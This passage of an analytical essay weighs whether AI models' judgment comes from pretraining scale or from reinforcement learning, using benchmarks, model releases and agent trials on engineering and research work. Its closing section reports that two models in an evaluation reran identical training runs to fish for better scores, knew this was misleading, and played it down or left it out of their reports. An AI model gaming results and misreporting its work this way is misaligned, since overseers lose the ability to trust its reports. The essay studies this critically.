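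Training for reasoning gives a sharper contrast. The next table compares several models made from the same two base models. QwQ-32B was trained with RL for reasoning, and the two distilled models were trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics column covers problems that require a written answer, many of them from competitions.

| Model | Common sense | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
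| Qwen2.5-32B, base | 79.5 | 18.7 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 84.6 | 33.4 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 85.9 | 67.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 87.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.5 | 3.7 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 70.3 | 14.0 |
| The same, distilled from R1 | 70.5 | 52.4 |

Compared with ordinary instruction tuning, reasoning training improved mathematics by 34 to 39 points and common sense by 0.2 to 2.4 points. A tenfold increase in parameters improved common sense on these questions far more. The comparison is good evidence for the scale claim, and for the part of the elicitation claim about transfer, because it uses models that share a base and tests them on everyday questions. But the questions test knowledge more than its use, and they are easy enough that the larger models had little room to improve. As in the earlier comparisons, the training also concentrated on subjects like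 mathematics rather than practical decisions.

Training on a narrow subject sometimes seemed to damage common sense badly. After heavy training on code, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on common-sense tests fell from 76.9 to 54.3. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics fell from 64.5 to 34.1. But Harmon and colleagues found that some code-trained models put their answers inside Python programs or replied with a number where the test wanted a letter, so part of the loss may be in the ability to follow instructions. Training on a wider mix of subjects generally did less damage, and a small amount of reasoning training did almost no damage. It raised the 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model's mathematics score from 33.4 to 64.3, while its common-sense score slipped from 84.6 to 84.3.

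They found no consistent difference in forgetting between supervised training and RL. What the model trained on mattered more than the method.

### Where the 2026 models stand

SimpleBench has more than 200 questions with six options each. On its own leaderboard, nine people without special training averaged 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, from 2024, scored 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025. The newsletter writer Mikhail Doroshenko says Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%. The website Tabbit lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

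The best models now match or slightly beat the average person on SimpleBench. The human average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each, so it has a margin of error of about 5 points. The test can still separate weaker models, but it can hardly show that people do better than the best ones.

Some of this progress probably came from using more computation on each answer. GPT-5 Pro, which works longer on a question, scored 61.6%, against 56.7% for GPT-5 at its high setting. That gain of about 5 points is much smaller than the gain between generations. Developers changed both pretraining and RL between generations, so we can't tell from the leaderboard which was responsible.

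These models still fail many harder trick questions. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 impossible requests disguised as planning problems, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined to produce a plan 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models were below 30%. The models did worse on questions that contained more irrelevant numbers.

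These scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues tried each question on a strong model, kept the ones it got wrong, and rewrote the ones it got right to hide the trap better. A test built this way will be hard for similar models, even if they rarely make such mistakes elsewhere.

### The car wash and its control question

The car-wash question comes from a Mastodon user called Kevin. As *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) recounts, he tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk. The company Opper AI then tested 53 models, and only five answered correctly every time.

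But a model may answer "drive" because it favors the cautious option, not because the car has to be at the car wash. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that you can distinguish the two cases by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, where the user doesn't need the car and walking is the better choice. They wrote 100 pairs of questions like this, in which changing a few words removes the hidden requirement. One pair replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. People checked that each change reversed the better choice.

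If a model picks the option that respects the requirement with probability p when the requirement applies, and with probability q when it doesn't, its selectivity is

S = p − q

A model that always answers "drive" has p = q = 1 and a selectivity of 0, even though it gets every ordinary car-wash question right. The table shows some of the models from the study, tested in July 2026.

| Model | Respects the requirement when it applies (p) | Acts on it when it doesn't (q) | Selectivity |
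|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it inferred one in 18% of the cases where there was none. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the human raters' score, which is somewhat inflated because the same people's ratings were also used to choose which questions to keep.

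The models still make the car-wash mistake. When something has to be physically present at the destination, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for every other type of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires fitted to a car, they chose to drive only 46% of the time on average.

Li and colleagues also compared sizes within one family and found that scale didn't help. Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters all preferred walking to the car wash, and this preference didn't weaken steadily with size. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning first, and the test used only a few scenarios. Still, the result suggests that the steady gains on PIQA and CommonsenseQA may not carry over to questions with misleading cues.

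Asking four models to think step by step made almost no difference to their selectivity. The models kept their usual reasoning settings throughout, so this test doesn't compare reasoning on with reasoning off. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model in the main analysis, only one produced a reliable improvement, of 0.04.

Automatic graders can make the same kind of mistake as the models they grade. When Li and colleagues told an AI judge about the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong in cases where the requirement didn't apply. Without that hint, it made no mistakes.

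### Missing knowledge or unused knowledge?

A model that recommends walking to the car wash might lack the knowledge that washing a car requires the car, or it might have that knowledge and fail to use it. In the second case, better prompts or further training could fix the mistake without a larger base model.

The wording experiments suggest that models have the relevant knowledge but don't always use it. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 received a short prompt that made it set out the situation and the task before answering. It chose to drive in all 100 attempts and mentioned each time that the car had to be there. When the same instructions were placed inside longer prompts like those companies use in products, it succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so missing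 knowledge can't explain the failures. GPT-4's widely varying results on the Alice puzzle also support this interpretation.

Wu and colleagues reached this conclusion too. They took cases in which a model had identified the trap but gone along with the request anyway, and tried again with a gentle hint, with the trap pointed out, or with a question about the underlying fact without the story. The last two fixed more than 90% of the cases in all four models they tried. But the experiment covered only cases in which the model had already identified the trap, which for Claude Opus 4.6 were 13% of the questions. On another 41%, it went ahead without raising the problem at all. Wu and colleagues also found that telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible helped a lot, but their test has no feasible requests that look infeasible, so it can't show whether the model also began rejecting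 sensible ones.

The distance experiments by Li and colleagues show more clearly how models use the knowledge. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and measured how strongly each of seven models preferred walking, both to the car wash and to a coffee shop. In every model, the odds of walking were lower for the car wash than for the coffee shop, by a factor of between 7 and 24,000. The purpose of the trip therefore affected the answer even in the smallest model, but for six of the seven models the short distance outweighed it, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers.

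The models seem to have the relevant knowledge, but it has too little influence on their answers. How easily RL could correct this depends on how strongly a model favors the wrong answer. Across the six models, the average odds in favor of walking, the wrong answer, ranged from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. In the earlier formula for ideal training, a reward of 1 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the right answer by 22,000. That would reverse odds of 9 to 1, but a model that started at a million to 1 would still choose walking about 45 times out of 46. A model that reasons before it answers may start from better odds.

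Stating the requirement outright helped the weaker models most, adding 0.16 to Llama 4 Scout's score and 0.11 to Qwen3-32B's. It did little for the strongest models, which rarely missed the requirement anyway. This fits either reading, since stating the requirement helps both a model that fails to use a fact it has learned and one that never learned it.

On balance, most of the trick-question failures that researchers have examined closely happen because the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it. This supports the elicitation claim in one respect, because the ability is often present before anyone trains for it. But it weakens the forecast based on that claim, because training a model to use knowledge it already has would improve its common sense without more pretraining. It is still unknown how much such training can help in situations that nobody prepared for.

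### From quiz questions to long projects

None of these studies compares test scores with decisions on real projects, and there are reasons to expect a weak connection. Every test question makes it clear that there is something to work out, whereas the engineer had no cue to open a speed test that had passed. Greenblatt also complained about poor taste and judgment in 2026, when the best models were already close to the human average on SimpleBench.

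The tests also rank models differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro came first of ten models in Li and colleagues' study and tenth of twelve in Wu and colleagues' study. GPT-5.4 came ninth in the first and fourth in the second. One test offers two choices and the other lets the model write freely, which may explain some of the difference. But if two tests of the same kind of mistake rank models so differently, at least one must be a poor guide to judgment in general.

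Two findings seem more relevant to engineering than the overall scores. The first is that the same instructions stopped working inside a longer prompt. An agent on a long project reads far more text than any of these prompts contained, so it may do worse weeks into the work than its success on a short question suggests. This finding comes from one question put to one model, with 20 attempts for each long prompt.

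The other is the time lost to false alarms. Suppose a project has 100 automated tests and two of them are misleading. A reviewer with Claude Opus 4.6's rates from the paired questions would flag both, along with about 18 of the 98 good ones, so only one warning in ten would be justified. With the human raters' rates, it would be about one in six. Someone has to investigate each warning instead of doing more important work. A reviewer who suspects everything would therefore be a bad judge of priorities, but would still score perfectly on a quiz made only of trick questions.

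To find out whether any of these common-sense tests predicts judgment, researchers could run the earlier test of the dependence claim, in which two equally skilled agents work on the same project, and choose agents with different common-sense scores. Comparing all models at once wouldn't be enough, because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything, so almost any test would appear to predict success.

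## Released models as natural experiments

A new release is most informative when its developer has changed one stage of training much more than the others. GPT-4.5 had an unusual amount of pretraining, for example, and o1 had an unusual amount of RL. Both are also far larger than the models in the controlled experiments. But companies seldom disclose a model's size or data, and they usually change several things at once.

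GPT-4.5 shows how easily this can mislead, because its gain over GPT-4 probably did not come from scale alone. Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2 on it, and GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scores 137.6. OpenAI gave GPT-4.5 about ten times as much pretraining as GPT-4. But the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 134.3, and *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on GPT-4.5, estimates that models from that period were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4. Better data and post-training apparently added 8 points without any increase in size, and GPT-4.5 probably benefited from some of the same improvements.

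Distillation makes it even harder to tell which training stage produced an ability, because a model that learns from a larger one benefits from pretraining that its own size doesn't reflect. A model trained with RL also often writes many times more text before it answers, so part of its higher score comes from extra computation on each question.

Pairs of models built on the same base avoid some of these problems. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1 on Epoch AI's index, and DeepSeek-R1, trained from the same base with RL, scores 139.7. The version of Alibaba's 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasons at length scores 144.8, and the version that doesn't scores 139.0. So reasoning training and the longer answers that come with it add about 6 points. An updated V3 from March 2025 reached 137.1 without long reasoning, so some of the gain doesn't require it, though DeepSeek may have trained that version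 on R1's answers. The index also relies heavily on mathematics, code and expert knowledge, so a 6-point gain may not include any improvement in common sense.

### GPT-4.5: poor value or the wrong tests?

OpenAI's account of what each training stage contributes is close to the scale claim. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits bigger pretraining with improving "world model accuracy and intuition", and reasoning training with the ability to solve complex technical problems. OpenAI was selling the model, but it also published scores that allow a rough check. The table compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, its predecessor for everyday use, and with o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained heavily with RL for reasoning.

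| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| Freelance software jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 23.3 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

Many people saw these results as a failure. Andriy Burkov, a machine learning writer quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), concluded from GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 that a bigger model "no longer provides benefits" without RL for reasoning. OpenAI also seemed to lose confidence in GPT-4.5, and announced within two months that it would withdraw the model. By then it had released GPT-4.1, a far cheaper model that scores 137.5 on Epoch AI's index, the same as GPT-4.5. GPT-5 followed in August with a score of 150.

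GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains this with a hypothetical example in which GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, a model with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training would perform about as well overall. OpenAI was in a hurry, and post-training experiments were faster and cheaper on a smaller model. OpenAI's choice suggests that pretraining had become poor value in 2025, but doesn't show that pretraining had stopped working.

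Llama 4 is weaker evidence than Burkov's remark suggests. Its largest version, Behemoth, used more than three times the training computation of GPT-4, and Epoch AI notes that it didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies. But we can't tell from one disappointing run whether the cause was a limit of scale, poor data or mistakes in training. Epoch AI's index covers only the smaller versions, Scout and Maverick. Maverick scores 133.0, the same as DeepSeek-V3 and 4 points above the largest Llama 3.1 model. R1's lead over Maverick shows what RL can add to a model of that standard, but it doesn't show what a larger Llama would have gained.

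Burkov's claim is too strong in any case, because GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table without any RL for reasoning. In *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead* (Kantrowitz, 2025), OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the company had projected the model's performance from earlier models and was seeing the same returns from scaling as before. Each full GPT generation had used about a hundred times as much computation as the last, but GPT-4.5 used only ten times as much as GPT-4, so people who hoped for an improvement as large as GPT-4's were expecting too much.

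*Pre-training isn't dead* checks this from outside OpenAI, using eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months in 2024. They range from 1 to 405 billion parameters, and the essay assumes that Meta's methods changed little between them. It draws a line through a plot of their scores against pretraining computation, and GPT-4.5 falls on or above the line. But GPT-4.5 came out after all eight, and improvements in post-training alone could have lifted it to the line, which weakens this evidence.

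The case for GPT-4.5 is that it improved in ways benchmarks hardly measure. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that it "won't crush benchmarks" and called it "a different kind of intelligence" (Axios, *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet*, 2025). Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, tried it for a few days before the release and found everything a little better, but in ways that were hard to point to (quoted in Willison, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). He remembered having the same trouble when he compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5.

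Common sense could well improve like this, a little in every conversation, but a model that was only more pleasant to talk to would fit the same description. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57–63% of requests, depending on the type of request. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4.5, partly with data from smaller models, to pick up on people's needs and respond with more warmth, so some of that preference is probably due to post-training.

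I find the two software rows more interesting than the preference scores.

On software repair, where a model can run tests and correct itself, o3-mini was far ahead of GPT-4.5. On freelance jobs, it solved a third as many as GPT-4.5 and fewer than half as many as GPT-4o. Freelance work is closer to ordinary engineering, so these results fit the claim about common sense, which predicts that RL on checkable problems helps with similar problems and size helps with messier ones. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison involves three models and one benchmark, and the tools or instructions may have suited o3-mini badly.

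### How much more RL buys

If RL gave better value than pretraining in 2025, that may not last. Ord has estimated how long it can, using the few charts that OpenAI has published. This estimate is separate from his argument about how few bits a reward carries. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts showing how the model's AIME score rose with computation spent on RL and on answering. Both have logarithmic scales covering about a hundredfold range, though OpenAI left the numbers off.

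A hundred times more RL took the score from about 33% to 66%. A hundred times more computation on each answer took it from about 20% to 80%, so the same proportional increase in RL raised the score roughly half as much. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% through RL alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. In a later chart covering both o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL took the score from about 26% to 88%, which fits this estimate fairly well.

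Ord then estimates how much pretraining would give the same benefit as more RL. Earlier estimates, one of them from board games, suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times more computation at answer time to match the benefit of 100 times more training. For the same gain, RL computation has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as answer-time computation. Matching a GPT generation, which is about 100 times more pretraining, would therefore take about a million times more RL. By this estimate, tripling RL is equivalent to only a 1.4-fold increase in pretraining. Epoch AI is much more optimistic, and judged that tripling post-training had recently been at least as useful as tripling pretraining.

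More RL was still good value at first, because developers had spent so little on it. If RL accounts for 1% of the cost of pretraining, increasing RL tenfold raises the total cost by only 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Grok 4 seems to have reached that point in July 2025, judging by a chart from xAI. In October 2025, Ord expected perhaps one more cheap jump in reasoning ability.

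He also argues that most of the benefit comes from longer reasoning. In an early comparison of a base model with a reasoning model, RL raised the score somewhat at a fixed answer length, but letting the trained model write about 30 times more raised it further. This matters for cost, because the developer pays for RL once but someone pays for the long answers every time. It is less clear that it matters for ability. Base models can't make good use of 30 times more text, so if RL teaches a model to do so, the model has learned something useful, even if each answer takes more computation.

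The estimates are also uncertain because they come from unlabeled charts of scores on a single mathematics competition, and percentage scores have to flatten as they near 100%. They also assume that developers keep using the same methods and sorts of task. Progress hasn't slowed the way one might expect from Ord's argument. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 in August 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, close to the earlier pace of 14 points a year. This doesn't refute his argument, because developers may have found better methods or returned to larger pretraining.

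The assumption about tasks is the most doubtful one for judgment. Extending RL on mathematics may take a lot of compute because developers have already done so much of it. RL on reviewing designs or choosing between projects would start from almost nothing, and its first few tenfold increases could take as little compute as those for mathematics did. The obstacle would then be finding a reward rather than paying for the compute.

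### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model's technical report, *System Card* (2026), compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder software repair (SWE-bench Pro) | 53.4 | 57.7 | 77.8 |
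| Expert questions, no tools (Humanity's Last Exam) | 40.0 | 39.8 | 56.8 |
| Mathematical proofs (USAMO 2026) | 42.3 | 95.2 | 97.6 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 72.7 | 75.0 | 79.6 |

The system card does not give the model's size, though many people assumed it was much larger than its predecessors. The card mentions only a mix of public, private and synthetic data, followed by substantial post-training. The main public clue to the model's size is its price, about five times that of Opus 4.6. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes this as a hint that the model is about five times larger. But a company can also charge more because it is short of chips or has no close rival, so price is a rough guide at best.

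The scores don't settle the question of size either. The huge gain on USAMO, an American mathematics olympiad, only brought Anthropic level with GPT-5.4. The gain on expert questions looks more like the effect of scale, because those questions need a lot of knowledge and Mythos Preview was far ahead of GPT-5.4 on them. But *How good is Mythos?*, published the following month, analyzes public scores and notes that Mythos Preview didn't come first on SimpleQA Verified. That benchmark tests factual recall, the ability in which GPT-4.5's size had been most obvious.

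Another hint comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which followed nine days later and scores 155.9 on Epoch AI's index, only a point above Opus 4.6. If the gains in Mythos Preview had come from a training method that works at any size, one might expect Anthropic to have used it in Opus 4.7 too, though the method may have arrived too late for that model. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research but keeps the details secret, so the research could have been on pretraining, RL or both.

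### Did it break the trend?

A sharp break from the trend would be a useful clue, since a large increase in pretraining is one possible cause. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index, which includes many internal benchmarks, the company's models began improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster around the time of Mythos Preview. The range is wide because it depends on which earlier model marks the start of the faster period, and few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model precisely.

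*How good is Mythos?* compares Mythos with models from all companies and finds a much smaller jump. It estimates that Mythos would score 160.4 on the public index, about one month ahead of the trend. With a different choice of benchmarks, the estimate is 161.5, about two months ahead. Anthropic's models had been behind OpenAI's in some areas, notably mathematics, so part of the apparent acceleration was catching up. Sixteen days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scores 161.7.

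Memorization may explain some of the gains in software. Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had found serious faults in 82 of its 500 problems, which often made correct solutions fail. Since Mythos Preview failed only about 30 problems, it must have passed at least 52 of the faulty ones, and it is hard to see how without having seen some of the solutions. Anthropic disputes this because the model kept a wide lead after the company removed the problems that any model seemed to have memorized.

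The answer also depends on the subject. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of them on building exploits, and put the model about seven months ahead. *How good is Mythos?* pooled fewer cybersecurity tests and put it less than one month ahead. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimated that an early version of the model had a 50% chance of finishing software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The plausible range was 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes Todd's figure of 14 hours for Opus 4.6, so the estimate can't confirm a large jump.

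Todd considers four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's index. He finds it most plausible that the jump was a fluke or a case of catching up, or that Anthropic increased its training computation by an unusually large amount that it can't repeat. He finds it less likely that the model learned general skills for long tasks, or that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research. Even if he is right about the computation, nobody outside the company knows how much of it went into pretraining.

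### Solving open problems without good priorities

During 2026, AI models solved mathematical problems that specialists had worked on for decades. Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so the models couldn't have recalled them from their training text. Language models can therefore do more than repeat what they have read, but these results don't show which stage of training gave them the ability.

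A computer can solve an open problem with no common sense at all. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can't be the sum of fewer than five others. In 1966, a computer search found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵

which refutes him, and anyone with a calculator can check it. Many of the 2026 results needed long proofs that no such search could reach, so the models must have been good at choosing promising steps. That is a kind of taste, but a kind for which mathematics supplies a great deal of feedback.

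Pretraining, RL and repeated attempts could all have been essential. Suppose a base model would find a certain proof once in a billion attempts, and RL raises this to once in 5,000. A lab that makes 20,000 attempts and checks them with a program will then find the proof about 98% of the time. The same search would almost certainly fail without RL, and a single attempt by the trained model would almost always fail too. With weaker pretraining, RL might have had nothing to build on. To separate the contributions, a lab would have to give the base model the same problems and checker, and a very large number of attempts.

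The checker also helps explain why judgment seems so far behind. Without a checker, an engineer who asks which of two projects matters more gets only the model's usual recommendation. Even a model equally talented at mathematics and at setting priorities would produce results that look much more impressive in mathematics.

Even so, only one of 18 Anthropic staff surveyed about Mythos Preview thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The main weaknesses they reported included taste, understanding the organization's priorities and managing vague, week-long tasks. Developers have applied heavy RL to mathematics, and according to the elicitation claim the benefits carry over little to other skills, so the claim predicts this combination of brilliant mathematics and a mediocre grasp of priorities.

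But the same combination would appear if RL could teach judgment and developers had lacked a way to score it. The evidence therefore suggests that training in mathematics doesn't automatically produce good priorities, but it can't show that only pretraining produces them. Benchmarks, like RL training, favor tasks with answers that are easy to verify, and most of those available cover programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, but warned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks with answers that are harder to verify.

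A better comparison would use two models that are equally good at mathematics but differ in pretraining. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.4 come close, with 97.6% and 95.2% on the olympiad, and may differ considerably in size. If Mythos Preview made clearly better decisions on the same vague, week-long projects, that would support the scale claim. A firm conclusion would also require Anthropic and OpenAI to disclose how much pretraining each model had and whether either was trained on such decisions with RL.

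## What engineering work shows about skill, judgment and priorities

An agent that fails at an engineering project may lack the technical skill, or it may have the skill but spend its effort on the wrong things. Only the second failure supports the dependence claim. You can't tell the two apart from a final score, so the most useful evidence comes from people who followed agents through a project and from experiments in which researchers made some of the agents' decisions for them.

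### Months of useful work, poor priorities

For a Redwood Research article in early 2026, Ryan Greenblatt had agents work on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance on what to pursue and how to measure it, then left the agents mostly alone. They did what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work, so at most about a third of either project. In one project, the agents came close to beating a large closed-source product in some respects, though their version had bugs and lacked features. In the other, their program was impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its kind.

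The agents wrote low-quality code, but many of their other mistakes weren't technical. They often chose the wrong thing to work on, and they tended to declare the work finished before trying any serious improvement. Greenblatt had to remind them which measures mattered most, and to clean up their code, which he had already instructed them to do. He thought that 15 minutes of human advice every day or so would help a lot, because many of the mistakes, such as losing track of the overall goal, were obvious even to someone who knew little about the project. But the agents weren't very good at using advice.

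Poor choices did little lasting damage, because the agents could keep testing the software and correcting it. Greenblatt compares three groups of tasks. Agents do by far the best on work they can easily check themselves. They do much worse on work that only the trainer can easily check, and somewhat worse still on work that is hard for anyone to check. Developers can apply RL to the first two groups, so the large gap between them suggests that much of the success on big software projects comes from agents correcting themselves as they work.

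On a research task that required improving something experts had already optimized, the agents achieved about as much as a strong professional would in a few days to a little over a week. They weren't good at finding ideas, choosing which ones to investigate or deciding how much time each deserved, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Agents' poor judgment was also the main obstacle in Greenblatt's own safety research. He partly made up for it by having them work far more thoroughly, which included doing a lot of low-value work.

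These are one expert's impressions of a few projects, and he doesn't name the software, so nobody can repeat the trials. The models are also old, and the preference for small adjustments may already be fading. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about training an image classifier as fast as possible, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained most of their speed by shortening the training schedule, while Claude Fable introduced new ideas.

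### Research projects in which the engineering worked

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) separates skill from judgment more carefully. The researchers took two questions from other scientists' unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives an unfamiliar kind of data. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had five days, later extended to six, to write a conference paper on each question. They had rented GPUs, a budget for model calls and several AI reviewing tools. The scientists who had worked on the original questions then graded the results.

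The agents surveyed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. They needed a human to fix only one software bug, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the experts rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6.

Both experts found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. The agents' mistake was to drop those ideas after experiments that were too small. If a method improves a score by 1 point and the experiment has a standard error of 2 points, the result will show a loss 31% of the time, so an agent that gives up after one bad result will discard almost a third of such methods. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their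 budget for model calls unspent.

The agents' use of reviews is the clearest evidence of poor priorities. Over fifteen rounds, a reviewing agent never recommended accepting a draft. It raised many of the same objections as the experts, including one about hand-picked examples, which the experts considered especially damaging. But it listed these objections among many minor complaints, and the agents writing the papers gave every criticism similar weight. They narrowed their claims and added caveats when they should have redesigned the experiments.

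In a repeat of one project, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in many of the same ways but made the opposite mistake with money, spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left. The evidence comes from only five runs on two questions, and the instructions required a paper, which may have pushed the agents towards writing up negative results. The core team includes people known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and its members disagree about whether to call the main failure poor judgment, a lack of creativity or getting stuck on one idea.

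### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI tested agents on more ordinary work by giving them tasks from its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers and the design of research projects. Each model received about the same context as a new employee, with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

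Epoch AI graded the models' work by the standards it applies to its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Someone would still have had to reject or revise the work on every task. That isn't surprising, because a model can meet most requirements on average and still rarely meet all of them. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one independently 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time.

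The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information, while a human designer made a simple one. But Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable basic chart on the first try most of the time, so Hong and colleagues dropped that task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates it.

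One of the mistakes closely resembles the faulty speed test in the online shop. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It reported this as a key finding about the models' abilities. Like an average of 11 milliseconds, so many empty answers should have prompted it to check the setup. It had set the token limit itself and had the technical knowledge to fix the problem.

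*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, covers six newer models. Graders again compared the work with what Epoch AI expects of employees, and no model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to decide when it is finished.

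The two models are 17 points apart even though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the index evidently doesn't measure something that matters a good deal in this work. That could plausibly be judgment, or it could be practice with office software or graphic design. Neither company has published enough about its training to show whether the difference came from pretraining or RL.

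### Poor judgment or bad incentives?

A model may also do poor work because its training rewarded the wrong behavior. Greenblatt suspects this explains some of the apparent stupidity in his trials, such as leaving tasks unfinished. If an agent stops early because it was rewarded for doing so in training, a larger base model may not fix the problem, but a better reward might.

The best evidence for bad incentives comes from InnovationEval, which *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes. It tests whether a model can invent a training technique as good as one recently published by people. The technique to match was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol hadn't seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours to improve on a strong existing method.

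Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, apparently by copying older methods. Sol's technique also slowed training, and that figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules.

Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs and used the best results. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten will be about 1.5 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. Their written reasoning shows that both models recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol's report left them out. Both models therefore had the relevant common sense but used a method they knew was misleading.

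When Sol worked on the tabular-data question in the other study, it stated its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The instructions, tools and grading all differed, so the contrast doesn't show why Sol behaved so differently. But the same model, with the same pretraining, was careful in one project and misleading in another, so it is risky to treat either result as a measure of its judgment.

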